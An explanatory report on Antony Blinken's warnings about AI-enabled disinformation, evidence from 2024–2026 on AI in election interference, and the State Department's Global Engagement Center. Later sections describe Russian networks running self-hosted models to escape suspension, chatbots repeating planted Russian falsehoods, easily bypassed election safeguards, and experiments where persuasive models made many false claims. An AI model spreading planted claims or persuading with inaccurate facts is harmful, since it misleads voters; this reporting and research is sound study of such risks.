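# Antony Blinken on AI-enabled disinformation and democracy

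## Blinken's argument that AI makes disinformation more dangerous to democracies

Antony Blinken served as the 71st US Secretary of State from January 2021 to January 2025, under President Joe Biden. He had previously worked at the State Department and on the National Security Council. As Secretary, he spoke often about artificial intelligence (AI) and about disinformation. He addressed the two together most fully in a speech in Seoul on 18 March 2024, at the third Summit for Democracy.

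Biden proposed such a summit during his 2020 campaign, Newsday (2024) reported, and first convened it in December 2021. About 100 governments took part and made more than 750 commitments, according to the White House's *Delivering on the Biden-Harris Administration’s Commitment to Democratic Renewal* (2024). South Korea hosted the third meeting early in 2024, a year in which India, South Africa, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union all held elections. At the summit's gala dinner, South Korea's foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul (2024), put the number of national elections that year at about 80.

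Disinformation is false or misleading material that someone spreads in order to deceive. A wrong polling date is disinformation if someone sends it out to keep voters at home, but not if they pass it on in good faith. Open state propaganda, such as a government broadcaster arguing its government's case under its own name, may be badly slanted, but the audience can see who is speaking. Officials call it foreign information manipulation when a foreign state hides its role, or otherwise deceives people abroad, in order to shape what they read and believe. The categories overlap, since a broadcaster can tell deliberate lies under its own name.

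### The roundtable speech

Blinken gave two sets of remarks in Seoul that day. *Building A More Resilient Information Environment*, his remarks on disinformation to a roundtable of governments, companies and civil society groups, contains his full argument.

Blinken (2024) defined disinformation as material "deliberately meant to deceive and divide", then broadened his subject to include "other forms of false and misleading content". The second phrase also covers honest mistakes, which he did not afterwards distinguish from disinformation.

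Blinken started from the premise that people need reliable information to make decisions about their own lives and their countries. When he entered government a little over 30 years earlier, nearly everyone read the same few newspapers and watched one of three American television networks in the evening. By 2024, people were constantly receiving new information from everywhere. In his view, this created an "enabling environment" for disinformation, so crowded and confusing that states and other groups could undermine the facts on which open societies depend.

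Blinken said that digital technologies, "social media, and now artificial intelligence", were speeding up an already very fast pace of change, and that this had "created an accelerant for disinformation". In this account, AI speeds up the way people get information, and disinformation benefits from that speed. Digital Journal reported a more direct claim than the one he delivered, that the technologies were accelerating "the speed and spread of disinformation". In both versions, AI adds to a problem that existed before it.

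Blinken gave two examples to show that the problem is serious. He said disinformation had discouraged millions of people from getting vaccinated during the COVID-19 pandemic, sometimes with fatal results, and that hashtags such as "Climate Scam" had helped to delay action on climate change. He cited no study for either example, and AI played little part in both. The main disputes over COVID vaccines took place in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT brought generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request) to the general public.

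Blinken then made the forecast that most of the press picked up. With nearly half the world's people voting that year, he said, citizens and candidates "will face a flood of falsehoods that suffocate serious civic debate". "Suffocate" describes crowding out, so enough falsehoods could harm the debate even if voters didn't believe any particular one. He did not say that AI would produce the flood, or that the flood would change who won. His forecast could therefore hold even if no election result changed, but a finding that the volume of false material barely rose would count heavily against it.

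Blinken said America's rivals use disinformation to "exploit fissures within our democracies". By his account, they look for existing quarrels, feed suspicion and cynicism on each side, and discredit the institutions that might settle them. He conceded that people inside democratic countries make matters worse, some on purpose and others under the influence of bots and of algorithms trained on biased information. This is an important concession from a foreign minister, because diplomacy can do little about falsehoods that begin at home.

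From there he drew two conclusions, the first about rights. He said the distortion of public debate was "a direct threat to freedom of expression itself", not just a harm to be tolerated for the sake of free speech. He based this on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects the freedom to hold opinions "without interference". On this argument, someone who manipulates what a person knows interferes with the opinions that person can form. The reading is open to dispute, because the same article also protects the right to receive and impart information through any media, and a stricter reader would take "interference" to mean coercion, above all by the state. Blinken's American critics feared that kind of interference from government offices set up to fight disinformation.

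Blinken also concluded that helping societies withstand deception is "a vital national security interest" for the United States. He left his reasoning for this largely unstated, but presumably he meant that a rival who can turn a country's citizens against one another and against their own institutions can weaken that country without attacking it.

### How little of the speech concerns AI

From his opening words to his appeal to technology companies near the end, Blinken named AI in five sentences:

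- AI, along with social media, accelerates change and so accelerates disinformation.
- Citizens need media literacy, especially now that generative AI "can fool even the most sophisticated news consumers".
- The State Department was releasing a Democratic Roadmap, a set of recommendations that included encouraging platforms to label AI-generated content.
- The UN would that week adopt a US-led resolution on AI, with measures against "AI-enabled disinformation".
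- A working group at the summit would discuss misleading content and generative AI the next day.

Only the first is part of his account of the problem. The second gives a reason for a remedy, and the other three are announcements.

The foreign operations Blinken described relied on money, ownership and willing partners, not AI. Citing a September 2023 State Department report, he said the Chinese government had spent billions of dollars on propaganda and on manipulating information worldwide. It had bought cable television platforms in Africa and left international news channels out of the subscription packages. In Southeast Asia, it had used local subsidiaries to secretly buy media companies, which then ran heavily pro-Chinese news. Russia had passed its own material through Latin American outlets to make it look local. The African case is not disinformation in the strict sense, because dropping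 a rival's channel does not broadcast a false statement. The cases support Blinken's view that hostile states work hard to shape what foreigners read and watch, but they cannot show how much AI adds.

Blinken wanted governments to expose foreign operations immediately and, over the longer term, to make their publics harder to deceive. He compared this to vaccinating people during a pandemic while preparing for the next one, and to chasing hackers while building layers of cybersecurity. His long-term measures were protecting journalists, opening government records, keeping media regulators independent, distributing state advertising fairly and telling the public who owns the media. He cited Finnish primary schools that teach children about disinformation, Taiwanese classes for older people in rural areas, and a US aid program in Moldova that had helped news outlets raise their revenues by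 138 percent. Media Rights Agenda's *U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Calls on Governments to Uphold Media Freedom* quotes his closing thought that accurate information "is a public good", which fits this emphasis on paying for journalism and teaching people to use it. Nearly all of these measures would have made sense in 2010. That is a strength if the underlying weakness lies in the audience and the press, because better habits and better sources help against any lie, whether or not it was made with AI.

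In the sentence about media literacy, Blinken presented the danger of AI as its realism. Elsewhere in the speech he presented it as speed, and the two dangers call for different answers. If generative AI can fool the most sophisticated news consumers, then teaching everyone else to be sophisticated will not be enough, at least against a convincing deepfake (AI-made or AI-altered sound, image or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not). Viewers need outside help, such as a label or a technical record of where the video came from. Blinken mentioned labels a few minutes later but did not connect them to this problem or say which of the two dangers worried him more.

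Some press coverage gave AI a larger role than Blinken did. Inter Press Service's *World’s democracies threatened by disinformation generated by artificial intelligence* (2024) described the "flood" as "triggered in part by" the rise of AI, immediately followed by words from Blinken's other remarks that day. VOA's *Blinken Warns Democracy Summit of Dangers of Disinformation* (2024), from the US government's international broadcaster, stayed closer to the speech and held social media and AI jointly responsible.

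### The ministerial remarks of the same day

Those other remarks, to the summit's ministerial conference, focused on AI. The Korea Economic Institute's *Korea’s 2024 Summit for Democracy Takes Aim at AI* (2024) quotes Blinken's call for making sure that AI and digital tools "actually spur democratic renewal and do not undermine it". Democratic renewal was the summit's term for repairing and strengthening democratic government. Blinken saw a clear need for such repair, and VOA's *Blinken on Safeguarding Democracy* quotes him on "nearly two decades of democratic backsliding" in many countries.

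VOA's *Promoting the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* contains the longest extracts on AI. Blinken argued that democracies have to lead the world in AI innovation so that they can also lead in "setting the norms, the standards, the rules" for its use. He also said that some governments were using AI tools, "like facial recognition and bots", to watch their own citizens, harass journalists and dissidents, and spread false information that "undermines free and fair elections" or sets one part of society against another.

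This is the most direct link between AI, disinformation and elections that Blinken made in Seoul. He treated AI here as a tool of particular governments, whereas in the roundtable speech it was a background condition that helped anyone spread a lie. But he named none of these governments and gave no example of an election in which they had used AI. Disinformation also comes last in his list, after surveillance and harassment, and a government's use of AI is easiest to document in surveillance. His host, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea, was blunter, telling the same conference that fake news made with AI and digital technology threatens democratic systems themselves, as the Korea Economic Institute reported.

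Leading in innovation has a drawback that Blinken did not discuss. The leading AI companies in 2024 were mostly American, and propagandists as well as teachers can use the better image and voice generators these companies build. A technical lead may well bring influence over the rules, but until binding rules exist, it also improves the tools for deception.

### From Seoul to the Security Council

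Blinken returned to the subject several times in the months after Seoul, though his emphasis shifted. In *2024 RSA Conference Address*, a May speech to the cybersecurity industry, Blinken (2024) accused strategic rivals of "employing AI-based tools to deepen polarization and undermine democracies". He listed false information as one of AI's risks, alongside lost jobs, discrimination and autonomous weapons.

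In June, in *A Conversation on Artificial Intelligence (AI) at State*, Blinken (2024) told his staff that AI could also help combat disinformation, which he called "one of the poisons in the international system today". He described a program already in use at the department that could take in a million articles a day in more than a hundred languages, then translate and summarize them. He said this work would take people hours or be impossible. His Seoul argument considered only how speed helps people who spread falsehoods, but AI also speeds up the work of those who track falsehoods. Blinken never tried to settle the empirical question of whether AI helps one side more than the other. A few weeks later, in the Aspen Security Forum's *Fireside Chat with Antony J. Blinken* (2024), he called the information front "maybe the most intense" in great power competition but did not mention AI in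 that context.

Blinken made his last major statement on the subject on 19 December 2024, a month before he left office, when he chaired a UN Security Council meeting on AI. The United States held the Council's presidency that month. According to the Council's official record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024), he began with the benefits, from new antibiotics to better forecasts of natural disasters. He then listed the dangers: more damaging and less traceable cyberattacks, surveillance of journalists and dissidents, and weapons whose algorithms malfunction and start a conflict by accident. He turned to the manipulation of opinion only near the end, saying that state and non-state actors were increasingly using AI "to distort public opinion, to manipulate geopolitical narratives" and to strengthen their cyber operations, and that this was "only going to get worse as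 AI advances".

In December, Blinken no longer mentioned elections, used the word "disinformation" or described rivals exploiting the divisions inside a democracy. He identified the potential victims more vaguely, as public opinion and international peace rather than the voters and candidates he had spoken of in March. He now presented AI as the driver of the danger instead of one accelerant among several, so that progress in AI by itself makes matters worse. Most of his proposals in Seoul had concerned schools, newsrooms and regulators, but he asked the Council's members to condemn malicious uses of AI and to help set, and "eventually enforce", international norms.

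The setting partly explains this. The Council deals with war and peace, and an appeal to defend democracy would have carried little weight in a body where China and Russia hold vetoes. Blinken had named both governments in Seoul, but in New York he accused neither of manipulating information, and he credited China with introducing a second General Assembly resolution on AI. The elections he had warned about in March were also over, but he did not tell the Council whether the flood had come, even though Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had just told the same meeting that predictions of a flood of AI-generated disinformation "have clearly been overblown". The other expert witness, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, was more cautious and said that much remained to be understood about the scale and impact of such risks.

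Blinken's Seoul forecast had a date, so it can be compared with what happened in the 2024 elections. His New York forecast is harder to test because he gave no date and didn't say whether "worse" meant more false material, more convincing material, or more people acting on it.

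## What AI has done in election interference since 2024

Blinken's warning combines several claims, some of which could prove true and others false. AI might let foreign states publish more disinformation, and it might make that disinformation more convincing. This might in turn change how people vote, or how much they trust the press, the candidates and the vote count.

Comparing how much an operation published before and after it started using AI would test the claim about volume. Testing persuasion requires an experiment that gives AI-made and human-made material to comparable groups of people and then compares their opinions. Effects on votes and trust are much harder to test, because a researcher would have to show that people who encountered the material behaved differently from similar people who did not, and that there were enough of them to matter. Prosecutors and sanctions officials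 usually offer proof that a government used AI in an election, but that alone does not establish any effect on volume, persuasion, votes or trust.

### The 2024 elections

At the UN Security Council in December 2024, LeCun dismissed the predicted flood of disinformation, without giving figures on it, while arguing for open-source AI models, which anyone can download, modify and run. According to the Council's record, he said that users had downloaded LLaMA, Meta's family of such models, 650 million times since mid-2023, and that developers had published 85,000 models derived from it. He ended by asking that regulation not hinder open-source AI. Meta, his employer, had an interest in whether the flood had occurred, because evidence of one would have been a strong reason to restrict open-source AI.

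The same month, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in 2024 elections around the world and judged whether each item was meant to deceive. For those that were, they estimated what similar content would have cost to make without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor.

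Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases of AI use in elections. (Their essay first said that most uses were not deceptive, which they later corrected to half.) Many of the 39 were campaign materials. Journalists in Venezuela used AI avatars to report the news without exposing themselves to government reprisals, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis spoke to voters through a clone of his own voice. The deceptive items would each have cost a few hundred dollars at most to make without AI. Kapoor and Narayanan also pointed to "cheap fakes", deceptive media that need no AI, such as a video of the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi edited to remove the word "not". The News Literacy Project found that cheap fakes were seven times as common as AI content among the falsehoods it documented about the 2024 US election.

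These counts are evidence against a flood of deepfakes, but they are a poor measure of foreign operations. WIRED's database held only known cases, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that many might be missing. A similar list from the German Marshall Fund, which began in September 2023, had 133 entries. Both lists count cases, so one fake phone call can count as much as a campaign of thousands of articles. A few hundred dollars is cheap for one video, but paying that much for every article on a busy website would be expensive.

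Kapoor and Narayanan's main argument, which does not depend on the counts, is that people seek out falsehoods that fit what they already believe. A crude fake is therefore enough for people inclined to believe it, and even a perfect one is unlikely to persuade others. AI makes falsehoods cheaper to produce but no cheaper to distribute, and most of the extra material reaches partisans who already consume plenty of falsehoods. Kapoor and Narayanan thought their argument might apply best to polarized countries with close races.

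The best-known AI fake of the American campaign was domestic. In January 2024, a recorded call imitating Biden's voice asked people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to PolitiFact, the New Orleans magician who made the recording said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, and the political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. Bruce Schneier, a public policy lecturer at Harvard, told PolitiFact that AI did not drive two of the major false stories of the campaign's last weeks, one about immigrants eating pets and the other about federal hurricane relief.

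Penalties like the consultant's may explain some of the restraint. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers, political consultants and other creators tend to use AI in obvious or promotional ways to limit their legal and reputational risks, which are much smaller for a Russian intelligence officer.

### Russian operations that used AI

On 9 July 2024, the US government announced it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 social media accounts belonging to a Russian "bot farm", a system for creating and running false online personas. According to the Justice Department's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners*, a senior editor at RT, the Russian state broadcaster, organized the development of the software. From early 2023, with the Kremlin's approval and money, an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, led a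 group that had access to the software.

The FBI and Dutch and Canadian agencies warned social media companies about the software, called Meliorator, in a joint advisory, *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024). According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, operators managed the personas from a control panel named Brigadir and used a tool named Taras to spread disinformation through them. An open-source program called Faker supplied the photos and brief biographies, according to *A Russian Bot Farm Used AI to Lie to Americans. What Now?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

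AI helped more to invent the account holders than to write their posts. The Justice Department gave four examples of posts from October and November 2023. In three of them, a supposed American posted a video of Vladimir Putin setting out his views, once in reply to a candidate for federal office. The fourth was a video about the number of foreign fighters in Ukraine. RT's developers had begun buying infrastructure in April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so the project did not start as a response to it. The department gave no figure for how many people saw or believed the posts.

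In December 2024, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise in Moscow, which the Russian ideologue Aleksandr Dugin founded. According to the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, the center used generative AI to produce false stories quickly and spread them across at least 100 websites that imitated news outlets, so that the stories appeared to confirm one another. The center built its own server for the AI tools because foreign hosting companies would have blocked it. Running a model on its own machine also meant that an AI company could not suspend it. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, paid for the network and contributed to the rent of the apartment where the server stood.

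The Treasury also accused the center of manipulating a video to make baseless accusations against a 2024 vice-presidential candidate. In the same action, it sanctioned an Iranian organization for planning operations to inflame tensions among American voters, but did not allege that the Iranians had used AI. The Treasury accused both of attempting to interfere, but did not claim that either had changed any votes.

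Analysts at the security firm Recorded Future examined the audience for Doppelganger, another Russian operation. One of them, Brian Liston, told CyberScoop that the AI-generated content had "negligible" reach, with at most a handful of views per social media post. The analysts suspected that AI had written the articles but could not confirm it.

### One propaganda site before and after AI

The best direct evidence on volume comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and had fictional journalists. In December 2023, the BBC and Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian operation. Researchers had already copied nearly everything the site had published. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) used this archive in *Generative propaganda* (a separate work from the one on creators) to compare the site before and after it adopted AI.

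Until about 20 September 2023, DC Weekly copied articles nearly word for word, largely from RT and The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site. After that, its operators used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. They also used AI to score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to use. They failed to delete some of the model's notes, including a comment that the article "adopts a cynical tone when discussing the US government, NATO, or US politicians".

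The study covers 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the site switched to AI, it published about 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the period before. Wack and colleagues chose that baseline because output had dropped in the two months before the switch, and a comparison with those months would have exaggerated the effect. They could not rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time.

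The total averages about 650 articles a week from a single site, DC Weekly. The Internet Research Agency, which ran Russia's social media campaign in the 2016 US election, needed a team of 400 to publish almost 1,000 items a week at its height, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. The comparison is loose because the agency's items included comments and fake personas, and DC Weekly spent most of those months copying articles.

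Wack and colleagues also concluded that AI had widened the site's range of topics, but one of their measures shows only that individual articles mixed more topics, not that the site as a whole covered more. They used a statistical model to estimate the share pᵢ of each of 28 topics in each article, then calculated the entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero for an article on a single topic and rises as an article mixes several. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. The change in subject matter is clearer. A second model gave each article a confidence score from 0 to 1 for whether it mentioned guns, and the average rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October. The average score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. Both increases remained after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

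AI helped DC Weekly's operators produce more material but made little difference to how persuasive it was. The researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the site switched to AI and ten published after, and asked how far they agreed with each article's main point. Both sets raised agreement substantially. The older, copied articles did slightly better, though not by a statistically significant margin, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. An earlier experiment, which Stanford HAI summarized, had also found that GPT-3 could write persuasive propaganda. GPT-3 is far weaker than current models, so the DC Weekly result may understate what a similar site could do now.

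DC Weekly's increased output did not necessarily include more false stories. Its best-known success was a false story that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, and members of Congress repeated it too. Wack and colleagues think the routine articles served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper, so that a dozen or so invented stories would pass as news.

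The method has since spread. The OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025) reports that the Russian network CopyCop has more than 300 sites and generates their articles with uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own machines. The entry is AI-generated, so its details may be wrong. If they are right, the open models that LeCun defended at the Security Council now help produce Russian propaganda in bulk, whether or not many people read it.

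### Persuasion by chatbots

AI has a clearer advantage when it can hold a conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) analyzed more than 91,000 conversations between British adults and 19 language models. The researchers told each model to argue for a set position on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with that position before and after, and the researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking with GPT-4o moved opinion 41 percent more than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained.

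The models were most persuasive when they supplied large amounts of apparent fact. Those told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Many of the claims were wrong. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. But the false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people, because a model told to make up information made more inaccurate claims without becoming more persuasive.

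Governments with modest computing power could use these techniques too. The team took a small Llama model and added a second model to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the Llama model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments that compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the debaters, who by then had trained against it. Blinken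 had described the danger of AI sometimes as speed and sometimes as realism, and in these conversations the advantage came from speed and quantity. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children, so it influenced behaviour as well as stated opinions.

According to Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025), David Rand and colleagues tested whether chatbots could shift voting intentions before the 2024 US election by randomly assigning 2,306 US citizens to a chatbot arguing for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The chatbots slightly strengthened the views of people who already agreed with them and had a larger effect on those who disagreed. Experiments during the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland gave similar results. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*,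 report that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a rating scale, which does not mean that 3.9 percent of them switched to Harris.

Participants in the voting study had agreed to take part in research and knew that the AI would try to persuade them. A foreign government would first have to get voters to talk politics with its chatbot at length, which the *Science* study identifies as a critical bottleneck. The chatbot would also have to seem impartial, because *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot is less persuasive when people think it is taking sides.

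The experiments measured opinions, voting intentions and donations, so they also leave the question of trust mostly open. Kapoor and Narayanan mention that AI could damage trust even if few deepfakes circulate, because once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine but embarrassing recording as AI-made. This is known as the liar's dividend.

### The 2026 midterms

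On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account posted a video, probably AI-generated, that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account. The network analysis company Graphika and other independent researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group that had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, in 2024. Private researchers had become more important for tracing such videos after the State Department's own tracking office closed in December 2024.

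By the next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the false claim to users who asked about it, according to NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. AI Overview cited sources that did not mention the matter. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US intelligence community's Foreign Malign Influence Center, analyzed the episode in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Russia has long tried to spread its stories through people and outlets that Americans already trust, she wrote. It used a fake persona to place articles on independent news sites in 2016, unwitting freelance journalists in 2020 and paid influencers in 2024. Chatbots give it another trusted channel, and they present a claim as an answer rather than as a stranger's post.

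This can happen without any special skill on Russia's part. When a false story first appears, reliable outlets may not have had time to check it, so a chatbot searching for the subject finds little else. Researchers call this gap a data void. Brandt thought it was unclear whether Storm-1516 had targeted the chatbots or simply benefited from them. Either way, there was a precedent. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) tested ten leading AI tools and found that they repeated false claims from Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network, 33 percent of the time.

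The products of two American companies passed a Russian falsehood on to people who may never have seen the video, a route that Blinken's speeches did not describe. A label on the video would not have helped someone who saw the claim only in a chatbot's written answer. Google and Microsoft had announced election safeguards in September. That same month, *The Second AI Election* (Norden and Harris, 2026) reported that the election safeguards of six popular AI models were easy to bypass.

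The Talarico case is strong evidence that AI tools can spread foreign disinformation close to a vote, but much weaker evidence about how that disinformation affected the vote. It also does not show what China or Iran did with AI during the campaign. Many of the 850,000 viewers may have lived outside Texas, disbelieved the video or already decided how to vote. Brandt was writing on 2 November, the day before the election, and even the result could not show the video's effect by itself, since a candidate can win despite losing votes to a lie or lose for other reasons. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare Texans who encountered the claim with similar voters who did not. For the chatbots, they would need to know how many people asked about Talarico and what answers they got. Google and Microsoft are best placed to know this, but neither responded to NewsGuard's requests for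 comment.

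## The Global Engagement Center: how it exposed foreign campaigns and why it closed

The State Department's Global Engagement Center would probably not have investigated the Talarico video even if it had still been open in October 2026. James Rubin, who led the center under Blinken, told VOA's Ching (2023) that its job was overseas and it left American elections to domestic agencies. The center tracked propaganda that Russia, China and others aimed at audiences abroad.

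The center grew out of a counterterrorism communications office that dated from 2011, according to *The Downfall of the Global Engagement Center and Disappearing Guardrails Against Disinformation* (Scherling, 2025). President Obama established it by executive order in March 2016, and Congress wrote its mission into law that December. *Foreign Disinformation* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, gives the center's legal purpose as leading and coordinating federal efforts to "recognize, understand, expose, and counter" foreign propaganda and disinformation meant to sway the policies of the United States and friendly countries, or to make those countries less secure or stable. That wording does not exclude propaganda aimed at Americans. The center's officials told the GAO that they focused on foreign audiences, though critics had already accused the center of straying from its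 mission.

### From detection to exposure

The center's analysts started with public material such as social media posts, local news, foreign government statements and websites with hidden owners. They searched for phrases, looked for inconsistencies in account profiles and traced how messages passed from one audience to another. They also compared findings with foreign partners, including the European Union's diplomatic service.

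Public material can show that two websites published the same story, but it often can't show who paid for it, so the center also used classified intelligence to attribute campaigns to states. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Guarding the Ballot* (2024), Rubin said he knew of no other government office where people who worked with the most sensitive intelligence agencies sat next to public diplomacy staff. The center then published what it could, sometimes naming the individuals involved.

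The Global Engagement Center relied on others to act on what it published. In its best-known report, the State Department's *Pillars of Russia’s Disinformation and Propaganda Ecosystem* (2020), the center explained that it exposed Russian tactics so that governments, journalists and researchers could investigate further. Rubin said in The Watch's *Information Warrior* that this report and later ones led to sanctions on media organizations that had worked as proxies for Russian intelligence.

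Rubin preferred to expose campaigns before they began, which he called "inoculation". He was proudest of a case in Africa, where the center learned that Russia planned to blame American research for dengue fever and to accuse drug companies of testing products on Africans. Such stories could have frightened people away from lifesaving treatment. The center named the people behind the plan, and Rubin believed this made the campaign less effective.

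He offered no measurement, and the effect of early exposure is especially hard to measure because a campaign that fails after being exposed might have failed anyway. Carrie Goux, another of the center's leaders, acknowledged this problem to Heilweil and Johnson in *Global Engagement Center leader talks disinformation, technology and reauthorization*. She pointed to Moldova, where President Maia Sandu won re-election after the center, Britain and Canada exposed Russian networks working against her, but said she was not claiming causation. When the interviewers raised Georgia, where the pro-Russian party had kept power, she replied that the center had not been deeply involved there. Citing Moldova as a hopeful sign while setting Georgia aside does not test whether early exposure works.

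### The Latin American campaign

On 7 November 2023, the State Department published *The Kremlin's Efforts to Covertly Spread Disinformation in Latin America*, the disclosure that Blinken cited in Seoul. The department accused the Russian government of funding a campaign across at least 13 countries to weaken support for Ukraine and stir up hostility toward the United States and NATO. It named three Russian companies, the Social Design Agency, Structura and the Institute for Internet Development. It also named four people, including Ilya Gambashidze, the Social Design Agency's director, and Oleg Yasinskiy, a pro-Kremlin journalist with many contacts in the Spanish- and Portuguese-language press.

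According to the department, the scheme worked as follows:

1. Organizers would recruit a group of editorial staff in one Latin American country, most likely Chile, along with journalists and opinion leaders from elsewhere in the region.
2. A team in Russia would write the material, and Spanish-speaking editors in Moscow, often using aliases, would make it sound natural.
3. The Latin American staff would review and edit it, then publish it in local media as if it had originated there.

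The department said the network worked mainly with two Spanish-language outlets, Pressenza and El Ciudadano. The network's main themes were that Russia's war was just and that Latin Americans could join Russia in defeating neocolonialism. The method did not require AI, since editors translated the material and local journalists gave it credibility.

The disclosure named people and companies but gave little evidence of results. The department said the campaign was under way, yet it described the central steps as things that "would" happen and did not cite a single article that the network had placed. That is to be expected of an early warning based partly on secret intelligence, but it left outsiders little to check. The Russian embassy called the allegations "unfounded", The Washington Times (2023) reported. The choice of targets had some outside support, since the European Union had already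 sanctioned the Social Design Agency and Structura that July for spreading propaganda about the war, according to The Record's *Russian ‘influence-for-hire’ firms spread propaganda in Latin America*.

Later accounts sounded more certain. In Seoul, Blinken said the United States had "unmasked" a campaign that was laundering Russian content through Latin American media. By September 2024, GAO was reporting, citing the department, that local contacts had published the material. The November note does not prove that they did, though they may well have.

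### The 50 expelled members

After the Latin American example, Blinken said that the United States had disclosed Moscow's hidden involvement in a Brazilian nationalist organization, and that a Brazilian party then "expelled 50 members tied to the Russia-linked group". This was the only consequence of an exposure that he cited in the speech.

In October 2023, the Global Engagement Center published *Exporting Pro-Kremlin Disinformation*, which described Nova Resistência ("New Resistance") as a neo-fascist group inspired by Aleksandr Dugin, an ideologue whose Moscow think tank the US Treasury later sanctioned for its AI-written news sites. The group had registered its website in Moscow, held events with Dugin and Russian officials, and helped recruit Brazilians to fight in eastern Ukraine. Some of its members had joined the center-left Democratic Labor Party (PDT).

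The expulsions happened, but Brazilian reporting contradicts Blinken's account of their cause. The news site Congresso em Foco had reported on the infiltration in June 2022, and the party's president, Carlos Lupi, promised then to expel those involved, but progress was slow. A year later, according to the site's *Líderes do PDT tentam expulsar movimento infiltrado de extrema direita* (2023), party official Matheus Felippe had identified at least 12 members and reported six of them to the party's ethics council. The same article described an online seminar at which the group hosted Dugin and played a recorded greeting from Russia's foreign minister, so the group did little to hide its Russian ties.

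In May 2023, Lupi asked for a full list of names so the party could expel those people at once. Congresso em Foco's *Por ordens de Lupi, PDT expulsa 50 infiltrados de extrema direita* (2023) reports that Felippe had secured at least 50 removals since then. The Brazilian Report (2023) dates the expulsions to around May, after press coverage, and says the party would not confirm the number. The American report came out five months after Lupi's order. A few removals could have come after the report, and American officials might have warned the party privately, but no source reports either. The available evidence suggests that Brazilian journalists and party members did what Blinken credited to the United States. This supports his belief that exposure can work, but not his claim that the center's exposure worked in this case.

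### Whether the center used AI

Officials gave conflicting accounts of the center's use of AI. In April 2021, its acting head, Daniel Kimmage, said that AI was helping it "identify coordinated activity", according to Nextgov's *How State’s Disinformation-Fighting Arm Uses Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He singled out topic modeling, which estimates what a text is about, and software for analyzing human language. The center had reviewed more than 200 outside tools and tested 25 in depth, and some of its partners had begun using them.

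Two years later, Ching asked Rubin whether the center was using AI against foreign disinformation. "Not at this time," he said, adding that he was not aware of any such tools. He worried that adversaries might use AI to translate their lies into a hundred languages instantly, a job that would normally take hundreds of people with knowledge of each country.

Internal records contradict Rubin's answer. FedScoop's *How the Global Engagement Center hopes to fight deepfakes abroad* describes presentations, mostly from 2022 and 2023, showing that the center had built its own software to detect AI-made images. One algorithm identified accounts that used AI-made pictures of people. Rubin may have meant only generative AI such as ChatGPT, or he may not have known what his analysts had. If AI includes the older language and image tools, the center almost certainly had some, though the records do not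 show how often anyone used them.

The center found little with those tools, and according to one presentation had not come across significant use of deepfakes. In another, from February 2023, staff wrote that deepfakes were not a current concern but that they should check for them again in about six months. Siwei Lyu, who studies deepfakes at the University at Buffalo, told FedScoop in December 2024 that the center's research had since become "more or less obsolete".

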